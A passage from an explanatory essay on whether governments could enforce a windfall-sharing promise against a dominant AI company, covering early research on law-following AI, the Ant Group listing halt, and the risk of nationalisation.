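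Research on law-following AI is at an early stage. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) broadens the idea from obeying particular laws to using legal principles and methods to guide how AI behaves. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which has 32 contributors, calls the technology only "plausibly desirable". The 2025 article describes itself as a first step, so it is too early to rely on law-following agents to enforce a debt.

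### Would states keep the upper hand?

There is a strong case that governments could still enforce the law against such a company. To become independent, it would have to secure chips, power, buildings, staff and customers all at once, and a government could stop it by controlling only one or two of these. Governments also have armies and police. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant's stock market listing two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised about $34 billion. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, later gave up control of the company.

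But China could manage without Ant's listing, and the Pentagon could turn to other AI suppliers. If a government relied on one company's AI for its defence, and a rival country had AI that was nearly as good, the government might think that shutting the company down was too dangerous. It might also be unable to judge the danger without using the company's own systems.

For the next few years, a large state would very probably win an open fight with an AI company, but it is less certain to start one over a promise to the rest of the world. Officials might prefer cheap access to the company's AI, or take the windfall themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that signing the clause could make a company a target for nationalisation. If the US government took over the company in the 2060 example and kept the $488.12 billion, it could give each of today's 340 million Americans about $1,436,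 instead of the $61 each would get from a worldwide split. People in other countries would have no practical way to make the US government share the money.
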